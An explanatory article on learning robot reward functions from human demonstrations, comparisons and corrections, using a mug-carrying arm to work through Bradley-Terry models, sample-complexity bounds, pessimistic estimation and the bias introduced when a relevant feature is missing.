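# Learning a reward function from human feedback with an incomplete feature set: how much data is needed and how well the result generalises

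## How a reward function is learned from people, and what the features decide

Reward learning methods, used in machine learning and robotics, infer what a person wants from what that person demonstrates, prefers or corrects. They produce a reward function, a rule that scores states or behaviours, and an agent such as a robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Researchers developed these methods because writing the rule by hand is hard, even for everyday tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither felt able to write down how much weight each factor should get.

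A learned reward can depend only on the features, which are the aspects of a situation that the learner can measure. In most work on robots, an engineer picks the features before learning starts. If they include everything the person cares about, the main question is how many human inputs the learner needs. If they leave something out, more data helps only up to a point, and it also matters which reward the learner ends up with and how an agent acting on that reward behaves in situations it was never shown.

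### The mug, the table and the laptop

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The person wants the arm to keep the mug upright, keep it low over the table because it would break if it fell from high up, and avoid passing it over the laptop. Roboticists have used versions of this scene for almost a decade. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) had people push a real seven-jointed arm in three tasks, one for each of these preferences. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) taught an arm about the laptop after the arm had carried a cup straight over it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a bystander to keep away from, along with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker that do not matter.

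A state $s$ is a snapshot of the scene: where the arm's joints, the mug and the laptop are. A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of states, here one complete trip across the table. A feature $\phi_i$ turns a state into a number. Suppose that tilt is 0 for an upright mug and 1 for a mug on its side, that height runs from 0 at the table top to 1 at the top of the arm's reach, and that the laptop feature is 1 directly over the laptop and falls to 0 at a horizontal distance of 0.3 metres, the radius that Bobu and colleagues chose. The usual reward is a weighted sum of such features, added up over the trajectory:

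$$R_w(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi), \qquad \Phi(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} \phi(s).$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per feature, and learning the reward means estimating $w$. Since the sum runs through everything, a trajectory matters to the learner only through its feature totals $\Phi(\xi)$. Two trips with the same totals get the same reward, however different they look to a person. With invented numbers, two routes might compare like this:

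| | Tilt | Height | Laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's weights | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | |
| Route A, straight over the laptop | 0 | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Route B, around the laptop, with an awkward twist of the wrist | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The person prefers B, because a little tilt is a smaller evil than coffee above the keyboard.

A weighted sum is a strong assumption even when the features include every relevant quantity. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a case in which the robot arm has to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. No weighting of separate features for the laptop and the open cup can express this, so the learner needs a third feature that combines the two.

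### Why the list is short

With three features, the reward function has only three unknown numbers, which a few human inputs can largely determine. Bobu and colleagues say this is why methods that update the reward while the robot is moving rely on a small set of hand-made features, as these methods receive very little input. Abbeel and Ng's test world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a separate reward for every cell would have meant 16,384 unknowns. They reduced this to 64 by grouping the cells into 64 blocks with one feature each.

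Features also let a learned reward apply in new situations. If the learner penalises being near the laptop, the penalty still applies around the laptop after somebody moves it, whereas a penalty on particular table coordinates would stay where the laptop used to be. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states more generally that rewards built on pre-determined features generalise better than a direct map from states to rewards, and that they transfer between scenarios that share those features.

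However, the feature list can be wrong. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person wants a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. The paper describes restricting the family of rewards as a trade-off that makes inference tractable but some preferences impossible to express. A neural network can work from raw measurements instead of a feature list, but it has far more to learn from the same few human inputs.

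### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, for instance by guiding a robot arm across the table by hand. In a comparison, the person watches two behaviours and picks the better one. In a correction, the person intervenes while the agent is acting, as Bajcsy's participants did when they pushed the robot arm.

Demonstrations carry a lot of information but are hard to produce well. A person steering a robot arm with seven joints, for example, has a lot to attend to. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) describe the shortage of high-quality demonstrations as a persistent problem in robotics. They also call comparisons very inefficient, because the learner has to recover a continuous function from binary answers. An answer to "A or B?" carries at most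 one bit, but it is quick to give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), contractors comparing clips of one to two seconds took three to five seconds per question on average.

A correction lies somewhere in between. Bajcsy and colleagues read a push as a hint about a whole trajectory: the robot bends its planned route in the direction of the push, compares the feature totals of the bent route with those of the plan, and shifts the weights by the difference,

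$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. When somebody presses the mug down towards the table, the height total falls, the weight on height becomes more negative, and the robot keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a learner can treat comparisons, demonstrations and corrections alike, as choices from a set of options. For a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have performed, and for a correction, every push the person could have given. Switching the robot off also fits, as a choice to stop it rather than let it carry on. But the learner is given the set of options only for comparisons. It has to assume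 the set for the other kinds of feedback, and a wrong assumption can spoil the inference.

### Two models of human choice

To learn from a choice, the learner needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. People are inconsistent, so the rule gives probabilities. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person picks $\xi$ from a set of options $C$ is proportional to its exponentiated reward:

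$$P(\xi \mid w, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} e^{\beta R_w(\xi')}}.$$

If the set holds only two options, dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by the top leaves

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_w(B) - R_w(A))}},$$

where $B \succ A$ means that the person prefers B. With $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for comparisons: the probability of preferring B is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For the two routes above the difference is $-2 - (-4) = 2$, so the model predicts that the person picks B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 88 per cent.

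The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine a reward at best up to a constant (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The formula also implies that a choice between two options with nearly equal rewards is nearly a coin toss. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot asking whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question nobody can answer reliably.

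The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the learner assumes the person follows the modelled reward. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random. At $\beta = 3$ the 88 per cent above becomes 99.8, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always takes the better option. Somebody who steers the mug around the laptop with perfect consistency looks erratic to a learner that has no laptop feature, so the $\beta$ that best fits this behaviour is low. Because $\beta$ and $w$ appear in the formula only as a product, strong preferences followed carelessly and weak preferences followed carefully produce the same choices. Researchers therefore usually fix $\beta$ in advance or limit the length of $w$.

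Both models simplify how people actually answer. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues found that human raters still make some errors however obvious the choice is, so their model assumes a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random.

### Where the methods came from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of finding a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour that is optimal for it. They also found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, which is still a difficulty for the field. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

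Abbeel and Ng avoided this ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an agent whose expected feature totals match the expert's gets the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are, so it can perform well without finding the true weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used probabilities to handle the ambiguity. Many distributions over routes match the expert's totals, and they chose the one that is as even as possible while still matching those totals. This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole trajectories. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 counts of road types and turns. On held-out trips, the predicted routes shared 79 per cent of their distance with the real ones, against 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route.

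Learning rewards from comparisons became prominent in 2017. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned driving rewards from comparisons that the system generated to rule out as many candidate weights as possible. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-made features with a neural network trained to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. They used this network as the reward for Atari games and, with 700 human answers, for simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. The reward models that now help to train language models are trained in the same way, with written responses in place of clips.

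### What counts as a good result

Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, closeness to the true weights is an awkward yardstick. Regret is often more useful. It is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one:

$$\text{regret} = R^*(\text{best behaviour}) - R^*(\text{behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest}),$$

where $R^*$ is the person's true reward. Take a learner that lacks the laptop feature and has the other two weights exactly right. It scores route A at −1 and route B at −2 and sends the mug over the laptop. The person, whose scores are −4 and −2, loses 2.

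Sample complexity is the number of human inputs a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, for example a regret below 0.1 in at least 95 cases out of 100. Generalisation concerns regret outside the training data. It is easier to generalise to new states on the same table, such as an unfamiliar starting position for the arm, than to a new environment, where the laptop has moved or the table is in another room. In a new environment, features that hardly varied during training may determine which route is best. For example, if the laptop stood in a far corner throughout training, every route kept clear of it, and the data fit almost any weight on the laptop feature. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories seen in training.

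The error in a learned reward can include estimation error, which comes from finite data and shrinks as data accumulate, and approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the learner cannot express the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's paper has a result on each. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows slightly faster than the number of features, and with the inverse square of the acceptable loss. If the true reward also contains a term that the features do not capture, the agent may do worse than the expert by an amount proportional to that term's largest value in any state, and more demonstrations do not reduce this part of the bound. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, but this part of the bound is small only when the missing term is small, which is not the case for coffee over a laptop.

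A missing feature causes approximation error. The learner without a laptop feature gives route B a 27 per cent chance of being chosen, but the person chooses it 88 per cent of the time. More answers about this pair move the learner towards the best-fitting reward it can express, but they don't supply the missing feature. Tilt is the only other difference between the two routes, so the reward that best fits this pair is one for tilting the mug.

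A missing feature is something the person cares about that the learner cannot express with any setting of its weights. An under-taught feature is one the learner has, but the human input gives too little information to determine its weight. More input of the right kind can still determine it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) call this kind of feature underspecified in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

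## How many human inputs are enough when no feature is missing

Suppose the arm can measure everything the person cares about, which is tilt, height and closeness to the laptop, and the person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The only error left is then estimation error. How fast it shrinks depends on how many comparisons the person makes and on what they compare.

### One weight

Take a reward with a single unknown weight, $w = 1$, and a person who compares options whose feature totals differ by $x$. The person picks the better option with probability $\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Statisticians measure how much one such answer teaches about $w$ by its Fisher information:

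$$I(x) = x^2\,\sigma(wx)\,\big(1 - \sigma(wx)\big).$$

The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of the answer, which is largest when both choices are equally likely. The factor $x^2$ appears because a change in the weight changes the reward difference by $x$ times as much. After $n$ answers, the standard error of the estimated weight is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(x)}$.

For options that differ by 1, the information per comparison is $0.731 \times 0.269 \approx 0.197$. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 509 comparisons, and halving it to 0.05 requires four times as many, about 2,035. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, 509 comparisons would take a person 25 to 42 minutes, and 2,035 would take roughly two to three hours.

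These figures depend heavily on how much the options differ. If they differed by only 0.1, the person could hardly tell them apart, and a standard error of 0.1 would take about 40,000 comparisons. If they differed by 10, it would take about 22,000, because the person would almost always give the same answer whether the weight was 1 or 2. The figures also depend on how precise the estimate must be. A standard error of 0.5 may be enough to establish that the weight is positive, and that takes about 21 comparisons if the options differ by 1.

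### Several weights at once

With more features, each answer helps estimate several weights, so fewer comparisons are needed than if each weight were estimated separately. In the mug example, the person's weights are −1 for tilt, −0.5 for height and −1 for the laptop. If the routes in each pair differ by 1 in every feature, with the signs drawn at random, the matrix version of the formula gives about 690 comparisons for a standard error of at most 0.1 on each weight. This is far fewer than three times 509.

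Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a general bound for $d$ known features. The learner takes the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$, the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. Write $x_i$ for the difference in features between the two options in the $i$-th comparison. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

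$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $w^*$ holds the true weights, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large rewards can get. Twice as many features call for about twice as many comparisons, and half the error calls for four times as many. Extra certainty is cheap, because $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm.

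The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the feature differences in the data, and the subscript means that the bound measures error in terms of that matrix. Written out for an error $e = \hat w - w^*$, the squared norm is

$$\|e\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e \cdot x_i)^2.$$

The bound applies to the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs that the person compared. It therefore guarantees accurate predictions for those pairs, but gives no guarantee about a combination of weights that no pair tested.

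Suppose the person only ever compares route A, straight over the laptop, with route B, around it with a twist of the wrist. Their feature totals differ by +1 in tilt, 0 in height and −3 in the laptop feature. From the answers, the robot can learn only the reward difference between the routes, which is 2. The true weights produce that difference, but so do a weight of +2 on tilt and 0 on the laptop, which would reward the robot for tilting the coffee and give no penalty for passing over the laptop. These weights are wrong by 3 and 1 respectively, yet the norm gives an error of zero. No feature is missing here, but the laptop feature is under-taught. Adding a comparison between two routes that differ only in tilt would be enough to separate the tilt and laptop weights, though the height weight would still be unknown.

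The proof bounds the error in the estimated weights by balancing the curvature of the likelihood against the noise in the answers. Near the true weights, the likelihood falls off at least as fast as $\gamma$ times the squared norm of the error, so a large error would make the observed answers clearly less probable. Randomness in the answers pushes the estimate away from the true weights, but with a strength of only about $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$.

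The same rate holds when people compare whole trajectories, with features summed over each trajectory, and when they rank several options at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings, split each ranking of $K$ responses into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the probability of the entire ranking uses the information more efficiently when data are plentiful. In their simulations with three features, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than for rankings of four.

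### Why a good estimate can still lead to bad behaviour

The behaviour with the highest learned reward may be one about which the person has said next to nothing. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which this ruins the result. With the mug standing in for their abstract features, it looks like this:

| Route | Passes over the laptop | Moves smoothly | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
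| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 for passing over the laptop and 0.1 for smoothness, so route 4 is best. Of the $n$ comparisons, all but one are between routes 1 and 2, which differ only in smoothness. The other, between routes 2 and 3, concerns the laptop. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person has about a 27 per cent chance of getting this one wrong. If they do, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives a positive weight to passing over the laptop, and the agent takes route 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. The expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, so more questions about smoothness cannot bring it below 0.1.

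The mistake barely affects the norm from the previous bound, because the laptop question makes up only one part in $n$ of the average. The estimate can therefore converge in that norm while the behaviour stays bad. The example is somewhat contrived, though, because the estimate would converge to the correct answer as $n$ grew if the laptop question made up even 1 per cent of the comparisons. The result is a reason to worry about lopsided data more than about maximum likelihood.

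The remedy in the paper is pessimism. The learner considers all weights within the error bound of its estimate, scores each behaviour by the least favourable of them, and picks the behaviour with the best such score. For a behaviour with features $\phi$ this comes to

$$\hat w \cdot (\phi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi - v)\big\|,$$

where $f$ is the size of the error bound and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. (If some direction has no data at all, the method adds a small constant to $\Sigma$ so that the inverse exists.) The subtracted term is large for behaviours that differ from the reference point in ways the comparisons rarely covered. In the example, with route 3 as the reference point, routes 1 and 2 lose a lot of their score because their value hangs on a single answer, while route 4 loses little. The regret of the pessimistic learner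 then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The choice of reference point matters here: route 2 is the most common in the data, but taking it as the reference would shift the large penalty to routes 3 and 4.

In general, the regret of the pessimistic learner is at most the rate $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, up to constants, times a coverage factor:

$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\phi^* - v)\big\|,$$

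where $\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best behaviour. The coverage assumption is that this factor stays bounded. It is a mild demand in one respect, since the data need to cover only the best behaviour and may neglect all the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with more than six features and enough data, no method can improve on this dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor. They ran the four-option example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size. The greedy learner's regret did not go away, and the pessimistic learner's did.

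Pessimism can make the learner miss the best route if nobody was asked about it. A pessimistic arm that has only seen comparisons between routes over the laptop may mark down every route around it as unfamiliar. The guarantee still extends to any other reference behaviour, so the learner does nearly as well as the best behaviour that the data cover well. Language-model developers use something similar when they penalise a model for straying far from its original behaviour during training. Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a reason why this penalty helps. Such penalties are an approximation, because the exact pessimistic calculation is usually impractical for neural networks.

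### Margin and connectivity

Often the learner only needs to rank two options correctly and doesn't need the exact weights. Pukdee and colleagues analysed this case for any family of reward functions, including neural networks. They call the true reward difference between two options the margin. The learner ranks the options correctly if its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

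Connectivity describes how well the comparisons in the training data control that error on the pairs that matter later. To compute it, take any two reward functions that the learner could express. Divide their mean squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs by their disagreement on the test options, measured as the variance of the difference between the two functions. Connectivity, written $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$, is the smallest value this ratio can take. A low value means that two candidate rewards can look almost the same in training and differ widely at test time. For a learner that can express the true reward, the share of test pairs ranked correctly satisfies, with high probability and for every threshold $k > 0$,

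$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; D\,\frac{\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}.$$

$D$ is a constant. The complexity term grows with the richness of the reward family and shrinks as the number of comparisons increases. A high threshold makes the second term small, but fewer pairs meet the threshold.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity has a closed form. Let $\Sigma_P$ be the covariance of feature differences in the training pairs and $\Sigma_Q$ the covariance in the test pairs. Then

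$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \lambda_{\min}\!\left(\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_P\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\right),$$

the smallest eigenvalue of the training covariance relative to the test covariance. Imagine routes in which tilt varies as much in training as in testing, while the laptop feature varies independently and with only a hundredth of its test variance. The connectivity is 0.01. The mean squared error on the test pairs is at most the error on the training pairs divided by this number, so combining it with the rate for $d$ features gives a guarantee that needs 100 times as many comparisons. If the laptop feature never varies in training, connectivity is zero and there is no guarantee at all.

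The name comes from the case without features, in which each option has its own score. The comparisons form a graph in which each option is a point and a line joins two points if people compare those options. If the graph has two separate pieces, no number of answers will show how the scores in one piece relate to those in the other.

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network. Spacing the true rewards evenly, which widened the smallest margins without changing the order, made the learner more accurate, mostly when data were scarce. They then varied how strongly the sampling of rejected options favoured high or low rewards. Strongly favouring either gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. This is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure, and the rewards that the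 data do not distinguish may not include the true one. Directly raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

Their test on real preferences used four public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs of responses, using features from a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated all four rewards on test pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

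| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many safety comparisons, which cover the general instructions in UltraFeedback poorly. Both datasets have low connectivity and low accuracy despite wide margins. SHP has the highest connectivity and ranks second in accuracy, despite having the narrowest margins.

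The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from only four datasets. HH-RLHF has a wider margin than PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly four times its connectivity, yet it does no better. UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set is also oddly low, at about 0.0009, when the formula would give 1 if training and test pairs came from the same distribution. This is probably because the smallest of thousands of eigenvalues is hard to estimate from limited data. If so, the connectivity values are more useful for ranking datasets than for calculating the bound. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

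### The fewest inputs that could suffice

Each comparison would be much more informative if people never made mistakes. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who weighs efficiency against sustainability. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the traveller prefers the motorway, the 0.8 gained in sustainability must outweigh the 0.3 lost in efficiency. A single reliable answer therefore shows that efficiency counts for less than $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$ times as much as sustainability.

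Each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and rules out one side. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits a linear reward this way, and its output is the region of weights consistent with every answer so far. If one unknown number lies between 0 and 1 and each question halves the remaining interval, seven correct answers locate it to within 0.01. When answers are noisy, the error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so the same precision takes hundreds or thousands of answers. Unless the method allows for errors, a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

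Learning the weights of $p$ features takes at least $p + 1$ different trajectories. In the best case $p + 1$ are enough, because well-chosen trajectories can differ in $p$ independent directions, one for each unknown weight. The mug example has three weights, so it would need at least four trajectories. However, a person may have to compare the same trajectories many times. In the example with one weight, two options were enough to learn it, but reducing the standard error to 0.1 took 509 answers.

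### Demonstrations

The same information formula applies to demonstrations, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the information one choice gives about a single weight equals the variance of the feature total across the options, with each option weighted by its probability of being chosen. For two options, this is $x^2\sigma(1-\sigma)$. If the person chooses among four options with feature totals 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the weight is again 1, the variance is about 0.62. A standard error of 0.1 then takes about 160 choices instead of 509. Part of this reduction comes from the wider range of feature totals, since comparing only the options with totals 0 and 3 would take about 250 choices.

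The proven bound is far less favourable. Zhu and colleagues gave what they describe as the first sample-complexity bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, Ziebart and colleagues' method. It has the same form as the bound for comparisons, except that the required number of demonstrations also grows with the square of the number of possible trajectories. A task with ten successive two-way decisions has 1,024 trajectories, which multiplies the requirement by about a million. Seeing a person reject 1,023 alternatives surely doesn't teach a million times less than seeing them reject one, so the factor probably comes from the method of proof. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could reduce it.

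Abbeel and Ng's approach needs far fewer demonstrations, because it has to estimate only the expert's average feature totals. Suppose each total lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, all $d$ averages are within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ once the number of demonstrations reaches

$$m = \frac{\log(2d/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

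For three features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 240 demonstrations. For thirty features it is 355, an increase of less than 50%. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, an agent that reproduces the estimated averages exactly falls short of the expert by at most $\epsilon$. If only the Euclidean length of the weight vector is limited, small errors in many features can add up, and the number of demonstrations required is multiplied by $d$, as in Abbeel and Ng's result.

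These guarantees apply only to the task that the expert demonstrated. An agent can match the expert's averages on that task with quite wrong weights, and may then choose badly on a new layout. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees the same person do a series of different tasks, and each new task can narrow the weights further. Suppose the person always takes the better route. On the original table, going around the laptop adds 1 to the tilt total and removes 3 from the laptop total, and the person goes around. The laptop must therefore matter more than a third as much as tilt. Watching the same choice a hundred times would add nothing. On a more crowded table, the detour adds 2 to the tilt total and removes only 1 from the laptop total. The person goes straight over, so the laptop must matter less than twice as much as tilt. On a third table, the detour adds 1 and removes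 1.25, and the person goes around, which raises the lower limit from a third to 0.8. The ratio of the laptop weight to the tilt weight must therefore be between 0.8 and 2. If the person is inconsistent, repeating a table does help, but only to estimate the combination of weights that the table tests.

### What the constants hide

None of the general bounds gives a number of comparisons for the mug example. Zhu and colleagues leave $C$ unspecified, and $\gamma$ depends on limits to the features and weights that a designer may not know. Their paper also gives different versions of $\gamma$ in the lemma and its proof. In the proof's version, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91 if reward differences can reach 2, and about 3,200 if they can reach 4. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because they are calculated as if every comparison were the least informative possible. Comparing whole trajectories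 increases $1/\gamma^2$ further, since the length of the trajectory multiplies the possible reward difference. The bound of Pukdee and colleagues also contains an unspecified constant, and its margins depend on the reward the learner is trying to find.

The rate also depends on the assumptions. In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) studied random comparisons among a fixed collection of $N$ items whose features follow a normal distribution. Two comparisons that share an item are not independent. Some earlier analyses ignored this, so their guarantees hold only if each item appears in a single pair. When the overlap is accounted for, on the order of $dN\log^3 N/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to learn the direction of the weights to accuracy $\epsilon$, provided that $N$ is at least of order $d/\epsilon^2$, up to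 logarithms. More comparisons are needed when some combination of features varies little, much as with low connectivity. This bound is far larger than $d/\epsilon^2$, but it is only a sufficient number for one simple estimator, and much less data can be enough in practice. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a neural network with 5.9 million parameters that learned from comparisons among 80 images and scored 0.92 on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

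A designer can use the data to estimate roughly how many answers are needed. After a few dozen answers, the learner's current weights can be put into the information formula to get approximate standard errors, which also show which weights need more questions. These standard errors assume that no feature is missing. If one is, they still shrink as answers come in, but the weights settle on the best-fitting reward instead of the true one.

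## What comparisons teach when a feature is missing

Pukdee and colleagues proved what the best-fitting reward is under the Bradley-Terry model. It depends on the person's preferences and the learner's features, but also on which pairs of options the person compared.

### What the estimate converges to

A learner that maximises the likelihood of the answers is also minimising the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each answer, averaged over all answers. Take a single pair of options. If the person prefers A with probability $p$ and the model puts this probability at $q$, the average loss on the pair is

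$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that remains even if the model has the probability exactly right. It comes from the person's own inconsistency, so the learner cannot reduce it. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise. In the first mug example, the person picks the route around the laptop 88 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 80 per cent has a divergence of 0.02, while the learner without a laptop feature, which predicts 27 per cent, has a divergence of 0.83.

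Averaging over all the pairs gives the theorem. For a reward function $r$,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{\{A,B\}\sim\tilde P}\Big[D\big(p_{AB}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ does not depend on $r$ and $\tilde P$ is the comparison distribution, or how often each pair comes up regardless of the answer. (The full statement has a further constant factor, which equals 1 if no question compares an option with itself.)

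If some expressible reward matches the person's probabilities on every pair, the divergence on each pair is zero at that reward, so more data leads the learner to those probabilities whichever pairs are common. If no expressible reward does, the learner has to misfit some pairs, and the loss is lowest when the misfit falls mostly on pairs that rarely come up. Two teams could therefore question the same person, make no mistakes, and still learn different rewards because they asked about some pairs more or less often. For the same reason, a method that chooses its own questions may change the reward it converges to.

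### One known feature and one missing feature

Suppose the robot arm can measure the mug's height but has no feature for the laptop. The known feature is lowness and the missing one is clearance from the laptop, so that more of either is better. The person's weights are 1 on lowness and 2 on clearance, the same ratio as in the earlier example. In every question, route A is 1 unit lower than route B. In a share $p$ of the questions, A also has 1 unit more clearance than B, and in the rest it has 1 unit less.

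When A leads on both features, the person picks it with probability $\sigma(1+2) = 0.953$. When A is lower but passes closer to the laptop, the probability is $\sigma(1-2) = 0.269$. All these questions look alike to the learner, which has a single weight $w$ and predicts $\sigma(w)$ every time. The loss is lowest when this prediction equals the overall share of answers in favour of A:

$$\sigma(w) = 0.953\,p + 0.269\,(1-p).$$

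| Share $p$ of pairs where the lower route is also clearer of the laptop | Person picks the lower route | Learned weight on lowness (true weight 1) | Answers predicted with lowness only | Answers predicted with both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | −0.68 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.45 | 61% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 2.03 | 88% | 93% |

The person's preferences are the same in all three rows. At $p = 0.9$ the learned weight on lowness is too high because it also reflects the person's preference for clearance. If lowness were the only known feature, this error would not change which route ranks higher. But if the arm also had a correct weight for tilt, it would accept twice as much tilt as the person would to keep the mug low.

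The sign reverses whenever $p$ is below about 0.34. At $p = 0.1$, for example, the lower route usually passes over the laptop, so the person usually picks the higher one, and the learned reward increases with height. If somebody then took the laptop away, the arm would still carry the mug as high as it could.

Inflation and reversal also occur in ordinary linear regression, where statisticians call them omitted-variable bias. The teaching text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the bias as the weight of the missing variable times the slope from regressing the missing variable on the known one. In the mug example the slope is $2p-1$, so if the person reported reward differences as numbers, a linear fit would give lowness a weight of $1 + 2(2p-1)$, which is −0.6, 1 and 2.6 for the three rows.

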